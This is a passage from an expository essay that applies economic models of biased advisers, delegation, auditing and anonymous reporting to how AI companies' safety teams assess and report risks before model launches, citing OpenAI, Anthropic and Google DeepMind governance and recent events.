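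*Partisan Advocates* finds that people who already favor one side are cheaper to hire for this work than impartial ones. But Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) find in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that biased experts search less when others are also searching, so the decision-maker may do better with one biased expert than with two opposed ones. In their model, unlike Dewatripont and Tirole's, the decision-maker can't commit to payments that depend on the outcome.

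Advocates need evidence that the leader can check, or they may exaggerate, as the rival senders did in Minozzi and Woon's experiment. The leader must also be willing to act on what they find. If she delays the trial in only half the cases where the evidence warrants it, the bonus for finding flaws has to double, and if she never delays it, no bonus will work.

### Speaking order, written reports and outside judges

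Some rules don't require a new pay scheme. Prendergast's model supports having the superior speak last, because the worker can conform to her view only as far as he can guess it. The rule does little when everyone already knows her view, as when she has publicly announced a launch date. De Bettignies and Zabojnik add that if she keeps quiet, the worker may waste time on things she already knows. A superior may also do better without an opinion of her own. In *Why it Pays to Conceal* (Feess and Walzl, 2006), a superior who can detect bad projects both by herself and through an expert doesn't necessarily gain from extra information.

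Written reports can keep colleagues from copying each other. In the earlier example with a 40% chance of danger, the second tester repeated the first one's "safe", which left the leader's estimate of the danger at 18%. If both testers write their reports before they talk, both report honestly. Two "safe" reports then lower her estimate to 7%, while one "safe" and one warning leave it at 40%. If the initial chance of danger is 20%, written reports don't help, because each tester would hide a warning even if he had no colleague.

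If people must speak in turn, a common rule is that the most junior goes first. Suppose a new tester has a 50% chance of being an expert and an established colleague has an 80% chance. If the probability of danger is 40% before anyone reports, both are honest when the new tester goes first. When the established tester goes first, his report moves the probability to 7% or 86%, and the new tester just repeats it. But if the initial probability is 20%, the established tester should go first. The new tester would say "safe" whatever he found if he went first, but he reports honestly after a warning from his colleague. Ottaviani and Sørensen studied this question for experts with the same preferences but different abilities in a 2001 article, which Beniers and colleagues cite.

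A company can also have someone other than the leader evaluate the people who report to her. The worker in Prendergast's model then has no reason to guess the leader's opinion, but he may start guessing the evaluator's. This change doesn't make a team whose preferences differ from the leader's less likely to exaggerate, because the team still wants to change her decision.

Levitt and Snyder argue that independent auditors and outside consultants can report bad news freely because they aren't responsible for it. They lose that freedom once they have something of their own to hide. For example, an auditor who realizes he missed a fraud last year has the same reason to keep quiet as the manager. A consultant may also have been hired to support the person who brought him in.

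### When harm is rare, delayed or catastrophic

Scoring forecasts does least to encourage candor about rare disasters, where warnings matter most. If a tester believes that the risk of a disaster is 2% but reports 1%, his average Brier penalty rises by only 0.0001, or $1 if a completely wrong forecast costs him $10,000. Even a record of 50 launches without a disaster would be weak evidence about which figure is right, since the chance of such a record is 36% if the risk is 2% per launch and 61% if it is 1%.

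Early-warning pay has a similar problem when harm stays hidden for years. A dangerous product then looks like a success, and the manager in the example gets his bonus of 12 instead of the 6 he would get for a warning. The firm could pay 12 for a warning too, as in Kuvalekar and Ravi's rule of equal rewards, but then his pay would no longer depend on careful work. It could also withhold pay until the harm would have appeared, much as Manso recommends stock options with long vesting periods. But the firm can take back only what it withheld, which may be trivial next to the harm.

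Levitt and Snyder mention sending the mechanic along on the flight as a solution for airlines. This works because the mechanic would be in any crash, but the people who test a product may never be among those it harms.

Flat pay, secure jobs and written reports remove reasons to hide bad news even when disasters are rare, because they don't depend on outcomes. But they don't give anyone a reason to search hard for bad news. Advocates have that reason if the leader will act on what they find, because their pay depends on the decision.

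A company can also plant known flaws in some of the systems it tests, ask testers how likely each system is to contain one, and score their answers. This lets it score testers often, without waiting for a disaster. But the scores measure how well testers find flaws that somebody thought to plant, and testers may be much worse at finding the kinds that nobody has imagined.

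## Changing who decides and who receives the report

Pay schemes leave the leader in charge of the decision and the team reporting to her. A company can instead give the decision to the people who know most, set in advance what action a warning will trigger, or send the report to someone else.

### Handing over the decision

In economics, delegation means letting the better-informed party make the decision. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compared delegation with asking for advice and showed that a superior should delegate unless the gap between their preferences is too large relative to her uncertainty.

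In the earlier example, the leader wants a level of caution equal to the risk r, the team wants r + b, and each side loses the squared distance from what it wants. If the team decides, it always chooses r + b, so the leader loses b². With a gap of 0.1, she loses 0.01. If she instead listens to the team's "low" or "high" and decides herself, she loses 0.031 on average. Delegation makes every decision slightly too cautious for her, but it uses everything the team knows.

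When the team's reports fall into N categories, listening costs her

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

With two categories this comes to 1/48 + b², which is more than the b² she loses by delegating. With more categories, the second term alone exceeds b². She would therefore do better to let the team decide whenever its report carries any information. When the gap is 0.25 or more, the report carries none, and she loses 1/12 by deciding alone. Delegation is still better until b² reaches 1/12, at a gap of about 0.29.

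| Preference gap | Leader's loss if she listens and decides | If the team decides | If the team decides up to a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

In the last column, the team may choose any level of caution up to 1 − b, which stops it from overreacting to the highest risks. With this ceiling, some delegation is worthwhile for the leader up to a gap of 0.5, but the team's range of choice shrinks as the gap grows. At a gap of 0.4 the ceiling is 0.6, and the team wants at least 0.4 even when there is no risk, so its choices all fall in the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, trace the research on such limits to a 1984 work by Holmstrom.

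The most biased leaders are therefore the ones who won't give up the decision voluntarily. If the company's interest is the same as the team's, delegation saves the company 0.041 per decision when the leader's gap is 0.1, and 0.243 when it is 0.4. Only the first leader would agree to delegate, so someone above the second leader has to take the decision away from her. If the team is overcautious, however, a leader who refuses to delegate is protecting the company.

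A leader who feels sure of the answer also delegates less. If the range of risks she considers possible is half as wide, she stops delegating once the gap reaches 0.14.

Delegation helps the leader in this example because there are different degrees of caution to choose from. If the only options were to launch or stop, she would gain nothing by delegating, because she would either already follow every warning or prefer launching everything to letting the team decide.

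### Limits on the case for delegation

*Informational control and organizational design*, a later paper, shows that Dessein's result reverses if the leader can limit how precise the expert's information is. She should then keep the decision even when the gap is small. Suppose the gap is 0.1 and she lets the team run only a test that shows which quarter of the scale the risk lies in. If the risk is in the lowest quarter, it averages 0.125 and the team wants caution of 0.225. An honest report leads her to choose 0.125, and claiming the next quarter would lead her to choose 0.375, which is further from what the team wants, so the team tells the truth. Her loss is 0.005, half of what she would lose by delegating. This works only if the team can't learn more than the test shows.

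She may also do better to keep control if she doesn't know which way the team leans. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) found this in *Communication Breakdown*, using a model where the expert's bias is uncertain. If she knows that the team wants 0.25 more caution than she does, she learns nothing from its report and should delegate, losing 0.063 instead of 0.083. If the team is equally likely to want 0.25 more or 0.25 less, she still loses 0.063 by delegating. But she can now learn something from a report of "high", because a team that leans toward launching would say it only when the risk was above 0.75. She therefore loses only 0.048 if she keeps control and listens to the team.

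Dessein also found cases where the superior should delegate to an intermediary. With a gap of 0.3, the leader would lose 0.083 by deciding alone and 0.09 by letting the team decide. If she gives the decision to a manager whose preferences lie halfway between hers and the team's, the team can truthfully report "low" or "high" to that manager, and the leader's loss falls to 0.066.

Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes the superior worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A team that expects a veto has a reason to propose what she will accept, as the pandering adviser did, so she learns less about the risk from its proposals.

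A leader who delegates informally can also overrule the team. If the team sets caution at 0.4 and she knows the gap is 0.1, she can infer that the risk is 0.3 and change the setting, which lowers her loss by 0.01. Later teams would then stop trusting her and return to vague reports, which would raise her loss by 0.021 on each later decision. With a gap of 0.25, overruling the team would lower her loss by 0.063, and it would take three later decisions to offset that gain. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, model a long-lived superior who deals with a series of short-lived subordinates, and find that for small biases her best policy is to let them decide freely within a threshold. A leader who expects to leave after one big launch has much less reason to keep a promise to delegate.

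### Fixing the meaning of a warning in advance

A company can leave the leader in charge but restrict when the team may warn her. In the launch example, the leader with a threshold of 0.7 ignored warnings given above 0.2 but acted on a test that failed systems only above 0.4. She would also act on the team's warnings if a rule allowed them only above 0.4. A binding threshold is a cutoff like this that the team can't change after seeing the result.

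For a leader with threshold T, the lowest line that works is 2T − 1, which makes the average risk behind a warning equal to T. The table assumes that the company gains 1 from a safe launch and loses 4 from a harmful one, so launching everything would lose an average of 1.5 per launch.

| Leader's threshold | Lowest line she will obey | Share of launches she stops | Company's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
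| 0.6 | 0.2 | 80% | +0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 40% | −0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 20% | −0.8 |

Even with the most biased leader in the table, a binding threshold prevents almost half of the company's loss from launching everything, because the team stays silent about many systems that the company should not launch.

The team can't create the threshold just by announcing it, because it would still want to warn about every risk above 0.2, just as it would have called all of them "severe". The leader would therefore ignore both the announcement and the warnings.

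The team will warn too early unless it is penalized for doing so. Just below the line, a launch would be worth about 1 − 5 × 0.4 = −1 to the team, so it gains almost 1 by warning. If an outsider remeasures the risk behind one warning in five, the penalty for a premature warning has to be about 5, or five times what the company earns from a safe launch. Real measurements contain errors, so a penalty that large may also deter the team from giving justified warnings.

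The threshold also works only if the leader learns nothing more than that the risk is above the line. If the report gives the risk as 0.45, she knows it is below her own threshold and launches. A company that wants her to see the number must therefore also bind her to a rule that a risk above 0.4 stops the launch, whatever she thinks of it. Because this rule doesn't depend on her consent, the company can use the lower line of 0.2 instead. But she will then have a reason to attack the measurement or replace the people who make it.

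### A separate line to the board

A company can send the team's reports to someone whose preferences are closer to the team's, instead of restricting what the team may say. A board with a threshold of 0.5 would act on every warning that a leader with a threshold of 0.7 ignores, and the team would not have to change how it reports.

Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, compared banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board with banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The first group had better stock returns and return on equity during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Standard measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly didn't predict better performance. The finding is a correlation, and banks that already took risk seriously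 may have been more likely to have the officer report to the board and might have outperformed the others anyway.

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) explains how a stricter board can know less. A chief executive gets better advice from a board that he keeps informed, but an informed board can also interfere. Suppose the board's advice on a project is worth 2 to him, and he loses 5 if the board blocks it. A strict board would block half of the projects it knew about, so he expects to lose 0.5 by telling it and keeps quiet. A friendlier board would block only a fifth, so he expects to gain 1 and tells it everything, which lets it block some bad projects that a strict board would never hear about.

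When a safety team can report directly to the board, the board depends less on what the chief executive chooses to share. The chief executive may respond by sharing less with the team, for instance by giving it later or shorter access to a system. Direct reporting is therefore most useful when the team also has a right to see the systems it assesses.

In *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (2004), Guido Friebel and Michael Raith describe another drawback of letting staff bypass their boss. Managers may avoid hiring excellent people who could replace them. Suppose a strong deputy would make a manager's own work worth 3 more to her, and her job is worth 20. If staff can talk directly to top management, there is a 20% chance that the deputy impresses them enough to take her job. Her expected loss of 4 exceeds her gain of 3, so she hires someone weaker. If all communication goes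 through her, she hires the strong candidate. Firms may insist on the chain of command for this reason, even though it lets managers filter bad news.

This objection seems weaker for a channel that carries only safety concerns, because it gives a deputy fewer chances to show that he could run the department. The objection may be strong within the safety team, if a junior member's warning to the board also reveals that the head of the team missed something.

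### Auditors whom the audited firm doesn't choose

Outside auditors can also have a biased superior, since the firm they report on usually hires and pays them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but an honest one would have cost about $800 for textile plants, which made up most of the sample. Auditors therefore probably never took some of the readings they reported.

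The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat $900 per audit in the first year.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to remeasure 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

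To check auditors' reports under the old system, the researchers sent engineers to some of those plants without telling the auditors beforehand. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the engineers found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

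The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants whose owners weren't paying them, which makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors. Some misreporting continued under the new system, as auditors placed 39% of plants just under the limit for airborne particles, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

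Plants under the new system also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by noting that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. It had used such penalties in the year before the study, when it cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants. More honest reports would probably have changed little if the regulator had usually ignored them.

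The plants got all four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The remeasurement also depended on a second person being able to retake a chimney reading a few days later, which nobody could do for an auditor's judgment of how likely a rare disaster is.

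### Complaints that nobody can trace

A subordinate may be willing to tell the truth but fear retaliation from the boss. Anonymity only partly solves this. If the company investigates a manager only after somebody complains, he can infer from the investigation that somebody did, and in a small team he may guess who. He can also threaten everyone in advance. If the threat works, nobody complains, and it looks as if nothing is wrong.

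Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel modeled this problem in 2018 and concluded that the company needs a response policy that doesn't reveal what anyone reported, so it must sometimes act when nobody has complained. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues applied the idea to surveys at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. For some workers, the system kept every "yes" to a question about harassment but recorded a fifth of the "no" answers as "yes". The researchers call this hard garbling.

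Suppose 5% of workers say "yes". The system will then record 24% as having said it, the real 5% plus a fifth of the other 95%. If a manager sees a "yes" next to a worker's name, there is only a 21% chance that the worker complained. Workers also have less to gain from silence, because the system may record a "yes" for them anyway. The company can still recover the true rate by subtracting the 20% and dividing by the remaining 80%:

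(0.24 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.05.

The researchers asked 2,245 workers by phone whether their direct supervisor had mistreated them in the past year. The table shows the share who said "yes" under ordinary questioning, and how much garbling added to that share after the researchers removed the false answers.

| Type of harassment | "Yes" under ordinary questioning | Increase with garbling |
|---|---|---|
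| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points |

Garbling nearly quadrupled reports of physical and sexual harassment. Two other changes, friendly conversation before the sensitive questions and not asking which team the worker belonged to, had weak effects. The second result is a little surprising, since leaving out the team should also make a complaint harder to trace.

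From the same survey, Boudreau and colleagues estimate that 40% of teams had at least one victim of sexual harassment, but only 8% of those teams had two or more. A company that waited for a second complaint before acting would therefore miss most cases.

An older method asks respondents to roll a die in private and say "yes" if it shows certain numbers, whatever the truth is. Frightened respondents can ignore the die and say "no", and if enough of them do, a "yes" again points to a real complaint. Hard garbling avoids this because the system changes the answers itself. Workers then have to trust whoever runs the system. Some workers in the experiment may have responded to the assurance that reporting was safe without understanding how the garbling worked. The model behind the survey also assumes that nobody makes false complaints.

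A garbled survey could work in a small safety team. Suppose a company asks ten testers whether they have serious concerns about a launch, and the system sets two randomly chosen answers to "yes" in advance. If nobody is worried, there will be exactly two yeses. Three or more would prove that somebody is worried without showing who. The survey couldn't include the test result behind the worry, because a detailed technical warning usually identifies the person who ran the test. The board could learn from the survey that it should start asking questions, but it would need another way to protect the people who answer them.

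### When unreliable messages tell the leader more

Random errors can improve reports even when nobody fears retaliation. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, credit the idea to Roger Myerson, who described a sender with a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two situations. The receiver learns the situation if the pigeon arrives, but otherwise can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. Both sides do better than they would with a reliable pigeon.

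When the team wants caution set 0.3 higher than the leader does, the leader normally learns nothing. Suppose the team tried to raise an alarm only for risks above 0.1. Silence would then mean an average risk of 0.05, and the leader would set caution at 0.05. After an alarm, the leader would set it at 0.55. A team that found a risk of 0.05 would want caution of 0.35, which is closer to 0.55 than to 0.05, so it would raise the alarm even though the risk was below 0.1.

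Now suppose that 7.4% of alarms get lost and the leader knows it. Silence might mean a lost alarm, so she sets caution at 0.25 when she hears nothing. The team that found a risk of 0.05 wants caution of 0.35, so it is now better off staying silent than raising an alarm, which would lead her to set caution at 0.55. Because the team has less reason to exaggerate, the leader's average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.071.

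Blume and colleagues prove that, in this setting, a small amount of noise can help for almost every gap between the two sides' preferences. With the right amount, the two sides can do as well as they could with any neutral mediator who passes messages between them. But noise also creates many new equilibria, some of them worse, so the two sides can still fail to coordinate on the better one.

The leader in the example gains on average, but the channel is as likely to lose an alarm about the worst risks as any other alarm. When the risk is close to 1 and the alarm is lost, she sets caution at 0.25. A company worried about rare disasters would probably prefer the errors in a garbled survey, which keeps every real complaint but sometimes adds a false one.

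## What the models predict for AI safety teams before a launch

Whether any of these remedies could help an AI company depends on who writes the risk assessment before a launch, who reads it and who can overrule it. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mentions only an "appropriate governance function," but Google (2026) says a Launch Review forum approves model releases.

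| Company | Who assesses the risk | Who recommends | Who decides | The board's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | A committee may oversee the process |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report | The same experts, with comments from colleagues | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Usually hears afterwards |
| Google DeepMind | Staff, with outside experts as needed | Not named | Launch Review forum | Not named |

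OpenAI's arrangement is the closest to the launch example, in which a team advises and a leader decides. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising its framework, so the arrangement may change. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, but says only that the advisory group "may" review the results.

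If Anthropic's rule lets the officer block a launch alone, an officer with a threshold of 0.2 doesn't need to exaggerate a risk to a chief executive with a threshold of 0.6. The experts who draft the report still have to convince either the officer or the chief executive. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

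The companies have published little about who sets the assessors' pay and promotion. The assessors are employees, so these decisions presumably belong to managers who report, a few levels up, to the executives who want to launch. Anthropic bars outside reviewers, and anyone above them in their own organizations, from having a financial interest in the company, but this rule doesn't cover the employees who write the report.

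### Rules that change the cost of candor

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the largest models from retaliating against safety staff who report certain dangers to the authorities or to their superiors. The protection applies if staff reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. OpenAI (2026) lists the act among the laws that its Frontier Governance Framework addresses.

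Under its policy, Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously, promises not to retaliate, and gives them a choice of recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a summary every quarter.

These protections should help most when a team has withheld a result or skipped a required test. They do less for a tester who writes 25% when he believes 45%, because understating an estimate breaks no obvious rule. Retaliation is also hard to prove if he is denied a promotion rather than fired. Staff must also trust the promised protections. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that three fired safety employees allege retaliation, which OpenAI denies.

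Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The committee could give safety teams a second reader for their reports, with preferences closer to theirs, but only if it hears from them directly.

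In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR will publish its findings. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* adds that the team has six members and that Anthropic can ask for redactions only in categories fixed in advance.

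In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access may include source code, training data and talks with researchers, depending on the evaluation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September.

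### Estimates that follow the leader

Prendergast's model predicts that a team's risk estimates will drift toward a view the leader has announced. The prediction applies if she or someone close to her evaluates the team, and if nobody can check the estimates against outcomes. Much of a safety team's work rests on judgment. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like."

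Drift toward the leader's view would show up as a change in the team's risk estimate from one draft to the next. Suppose the drafts put a risk at 30% before the leader names a launch date and 20% afterwards, although nobody has run another test. The estimate may have fallen because the leader told the team something relevant, such as a plan to limit who can use the system. In that case, the team's private estimates should fall too. If only the signed drafts change, the team is conforming to the leader's view.

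### Dissent alone and in company

Concern about looking loyal should make testers less likely to dissent alone than together. In the earlier loyalty example, testers' results were perfect, the prior chance of danger was 20%, and the leader suspected that one tester in ten opposed the company and called everything dangerous. Here, two testers examine the same system, and the leader expects honesty from everyone who shares her goals.

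| Tester's report | Colleague's report | Leader's confidence that the tester shares her goals |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or dangerous | 100% |
| Dangerous | Dangerous | 87% |
| Dangerous | Safe | 0% |

A lone warning doesn't stop the launch either, because the leader takes the colleague's "safe" as proof. A tester who finds a danger but expects his colleague to hide it would ruin his reputation without stopping the launch. If he expects his colleague to speak up, he loses 13 points by warning too, but together they prevent the launch. Testers who care enough about the danger will therefore either both warn or both stay silent.

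This requires a leader who doubts her critics' motives and testers who can guess what their colleagues will do. Objections should then come in clusters or from people who are leaving anyway. The Irish Times describes something similar. After an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and publicly criticized the industry, one colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Within days, safety researchers at several companies voiced their own fears.

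A staff letter calling for a slowdown followed the breach of the AI company Hugging Face in July, so new evidence of danger might explain the letter. The September statements came right after one person's resignation, which fits the loyalty model better. But these people were objecting to the pace of the whole industry, and it may be harder to object to their own employer's next launch.

In Kim and Ryu's model of no-men, by contrast, a tester who knows he is an expert and expects events to prove him right may prefer to dissent alone, because he would stand out less if others gave the same warning.

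### Inflated warnings and coarse grades

The models predict that a team more cautious than its leader will exaggerate its warnings and that she will discount them, but only if the team is reporting judgments she can't verify. If so, the team's records would contain many recommendations to delay but few delayed launches. An outside evaluator with the same access would also rate the systems as less dangerous than the team did.

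Cheap-talk models also predict that safety teams will report findings to the leader in a few coarse levels. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical, and the claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include "unlikely," "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely." This fits the prediction but is weak evidence of strategic vagueness, because a company also needs levels to decide which safeguards to apply, and nobody may know enough to justify a precise percentage.

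The testers' private estimates behind each grade would be more informative. A wide range of estimates behind the warnings suggests that testers are exaggerating, as in the earlier cheap-talk examples, while a wide range behind the reassurances suggests that they are hiding bad news to protect their careers.

### Narrow tests, late tests and tests nobody runs

A product team that wants to launch has a reason to choose a test that misses too many dangerous models. Suppose 20% of models have a dangerous ability. A thorough test detects 90% of them and a basic test 60%, and neither raises false alarms. The approver accepts a model if the remaining chance that it is dangerous is below 10%.

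| Test | Models that pass | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 82% | 2.4% |
| Basic | 88% | 9.1% |

The approver accepts every passing model whichever test the team uses, so the team gets more launches with the basic test. With that test, the team also releases four times as many dangerous models.

The persuasion models still apply after the leader has decided to launch if her board, an outside auditor or a regulator needs persuading. The accord's auditors and board committees could therefore give companies more reason to choose easy tests, unless the auditors check the tests themselves.

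Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance includes examples of what an auditor might look for. Anthropic reported that some evaluations had omitted basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts, and that another round of tests had finished three days late. It judged that neither lapse posed much risk and said the delay had improved the tests. Publishing the lapses makes deliberate avoidance less likely.

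Companies also decide when a new assessment is necessary. Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model before its first outside release, but repeats the full assessment for a later version only if it judges the changes important enough. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis if it releases a model it considers significantly more capable. Someone avoiding bad news could describe a release as a minor update, so an auditor should look for releases that fall just short of the threshold for a new assessment.

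Search effort should fall once the company fixes a launch date, because a finding is then less likely to change the decision. In the launch example, a team with a threshold of 0.2 gains 5r − 1 when it stops a system with risk r. If a test produces hard evidence that the leader will act on, the test is worth about 0.98 to the team when her threshold is 0.7, but only 0.19 if naming a date raises her threshold to 0.95. The value falls by four fifths, even though the few results that would still stop her are the ones that show the highest risk.

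The decline should appear in the test log as fewer new lines of inquiry after the announcement, excluding planned tests and the effects of staff changes. Che and Kartik's model instead predicts more testing if the leader sincerely believes the system is safe and the team thinks evidence would persuade her. The log may therefore also be evidence of whether the team thinks she can be persuaded.

### Comparing private estimates with official reports

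If the leader thinks the risk is small, conformity leads the team to report less risk than it privately estimates, while cheap talk leads it to report more. Comparing the official report with the team's private estimates can therefore show which is happening.

Asking for anonymous estimates isn't enough, because a tester whose career is protected may still exaggerate if he knows the leader will read the result before she decides. A better test would collect three numbers from each assessor on the same day: a sealed estimate that an outsider opens only after the launch decision, an anonymous estimate for the leader, and a signed one. In every row of the table except the last, a team has tested a system and believes the risk is 45%. The distorted figures are invented.

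| What affects the team | Sealed estimate | Anonymous estimate | Signed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Conformity or fear for careers | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Exaggeration to stop the launch | 45% | 70% | 70% |
| Both pressures | 45% | 70% | 45% |
| Nobody ran the test | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When both pressures act on a team, they can cancel out and leave a signed report that matches the team's private beliefs. An auditor who compared only those two numbers would wrongly conclude that the team was under no pressure. The auditor also needs the anonymous estimate to detect the pressures. A team that avoided testing has no results to hide, so the auditor would need the test log as well as the three numbers to catch it.

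A small team can give useful results. If each of ten assessors were equally likely to sign a higher or a lower number, nine or more would sign a lower one only about 1% of the time. This figure assumes that they decide independently, which colleagues rarely do, so an auditor should repeat the comparison over several launches.

Embedded evaluators are well placed to compare sealed estimates with the official one, but their agreements would have to allow it. According to thezvi, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid creating sealed estimates, since one higher than the official estimate could become evidence in a lawsuit.

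For now, talk among staff is the closest thing to a private estimate. The Irish Times describes group chats in which people were franker than most of them had been in public, which looks like conformity. But people may also conform to one another in a group chat, and the article compares private talk with public silence, not with the risk reports that leaders read.

### Where AI companies differ from the models

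Staff in the launch example care about harm as much as the company does, but real employees may also hold shares, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. If a tester's shares gain him an extra 2 when a launch goes well, his threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.43, and the average risk behind his warnings rises from 0.6 to 0.71. A leader with a threshold of 0.7, who ignored him before, now stops the launch when he warns her. A leader with a threshold of 0.5 heeds his warnings either way, but now stops 57% of launches instead of 80%. Shares can therefore make warnings rarer but more credible. However, shares can also lose value after a disaster, which would make their owners more cautious.

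A leader has less control over the careers of testers with strong outside job offers. A tester may care more about his reputation with other safety researchers, who might admire a warning that his boss resents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claims that a company's practices also affect recruitment. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he describes asking new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them. Thezvi worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good cultural fit, which would make them yes-men before they start work.

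A public mission attracts people who already share the leader's beliefs, as in Van den Steen's model. Their sealed estimates would match their signed reports even if they all underestimated the same danger, and only someone from outside could discover the mistake.

Leaders who say they fear the risk complicate the predictions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), a chief executive, writes that AI brings "serious risks." People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. A yes-man would agree with such a leader about AI in general. If the leader has also announced a launch date, the yes-man has a second opinion to match, so he may make gloomier forecasts about AI in general but give a milder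 assessment of the next product.

A worried leader may also launch after an honest and alarming report. Suppose she will accept an added risk of up to 0.2 and believes that rivals' models create a risk of 0.3 whatever she does. She will then launch at any total risk up to 0.5, even if she and her team agree on every number. Google DeepMind's framework includes the capabilities of other companies' public models among the factors for deciding whether a misuse risk is acceptable. A launch over a team's objections therefore does not by itself show that anyone distorted a report or that the leader disbelieved it.

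## How recent AI launch decisions compare with the predictions

Nobody outside the AI companies has seen both a safety team's private estimates and its official report. The public evidence consists of leaks, interviews, resignation letters and the companies' own posts, most of them about OpenAI. In several cases, these sources show what staff told their leaders and what the leaders did next.

### A launch date set before the tests

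In spring 2024, the upcoming release of GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply a new testing protocol for catastrophic risks. The Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted in the Sun Journal, that testers squeezed the evaluations into one week to meet a May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. Three people familiar with the matter said some members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

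OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners," though the launch had been stressful. A representative of the testing team said that a week was long enough but that "this (was) just not the best way to do it." He also said that he and the company's leaders had agreed in April to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o instead if the team found anything alarming.

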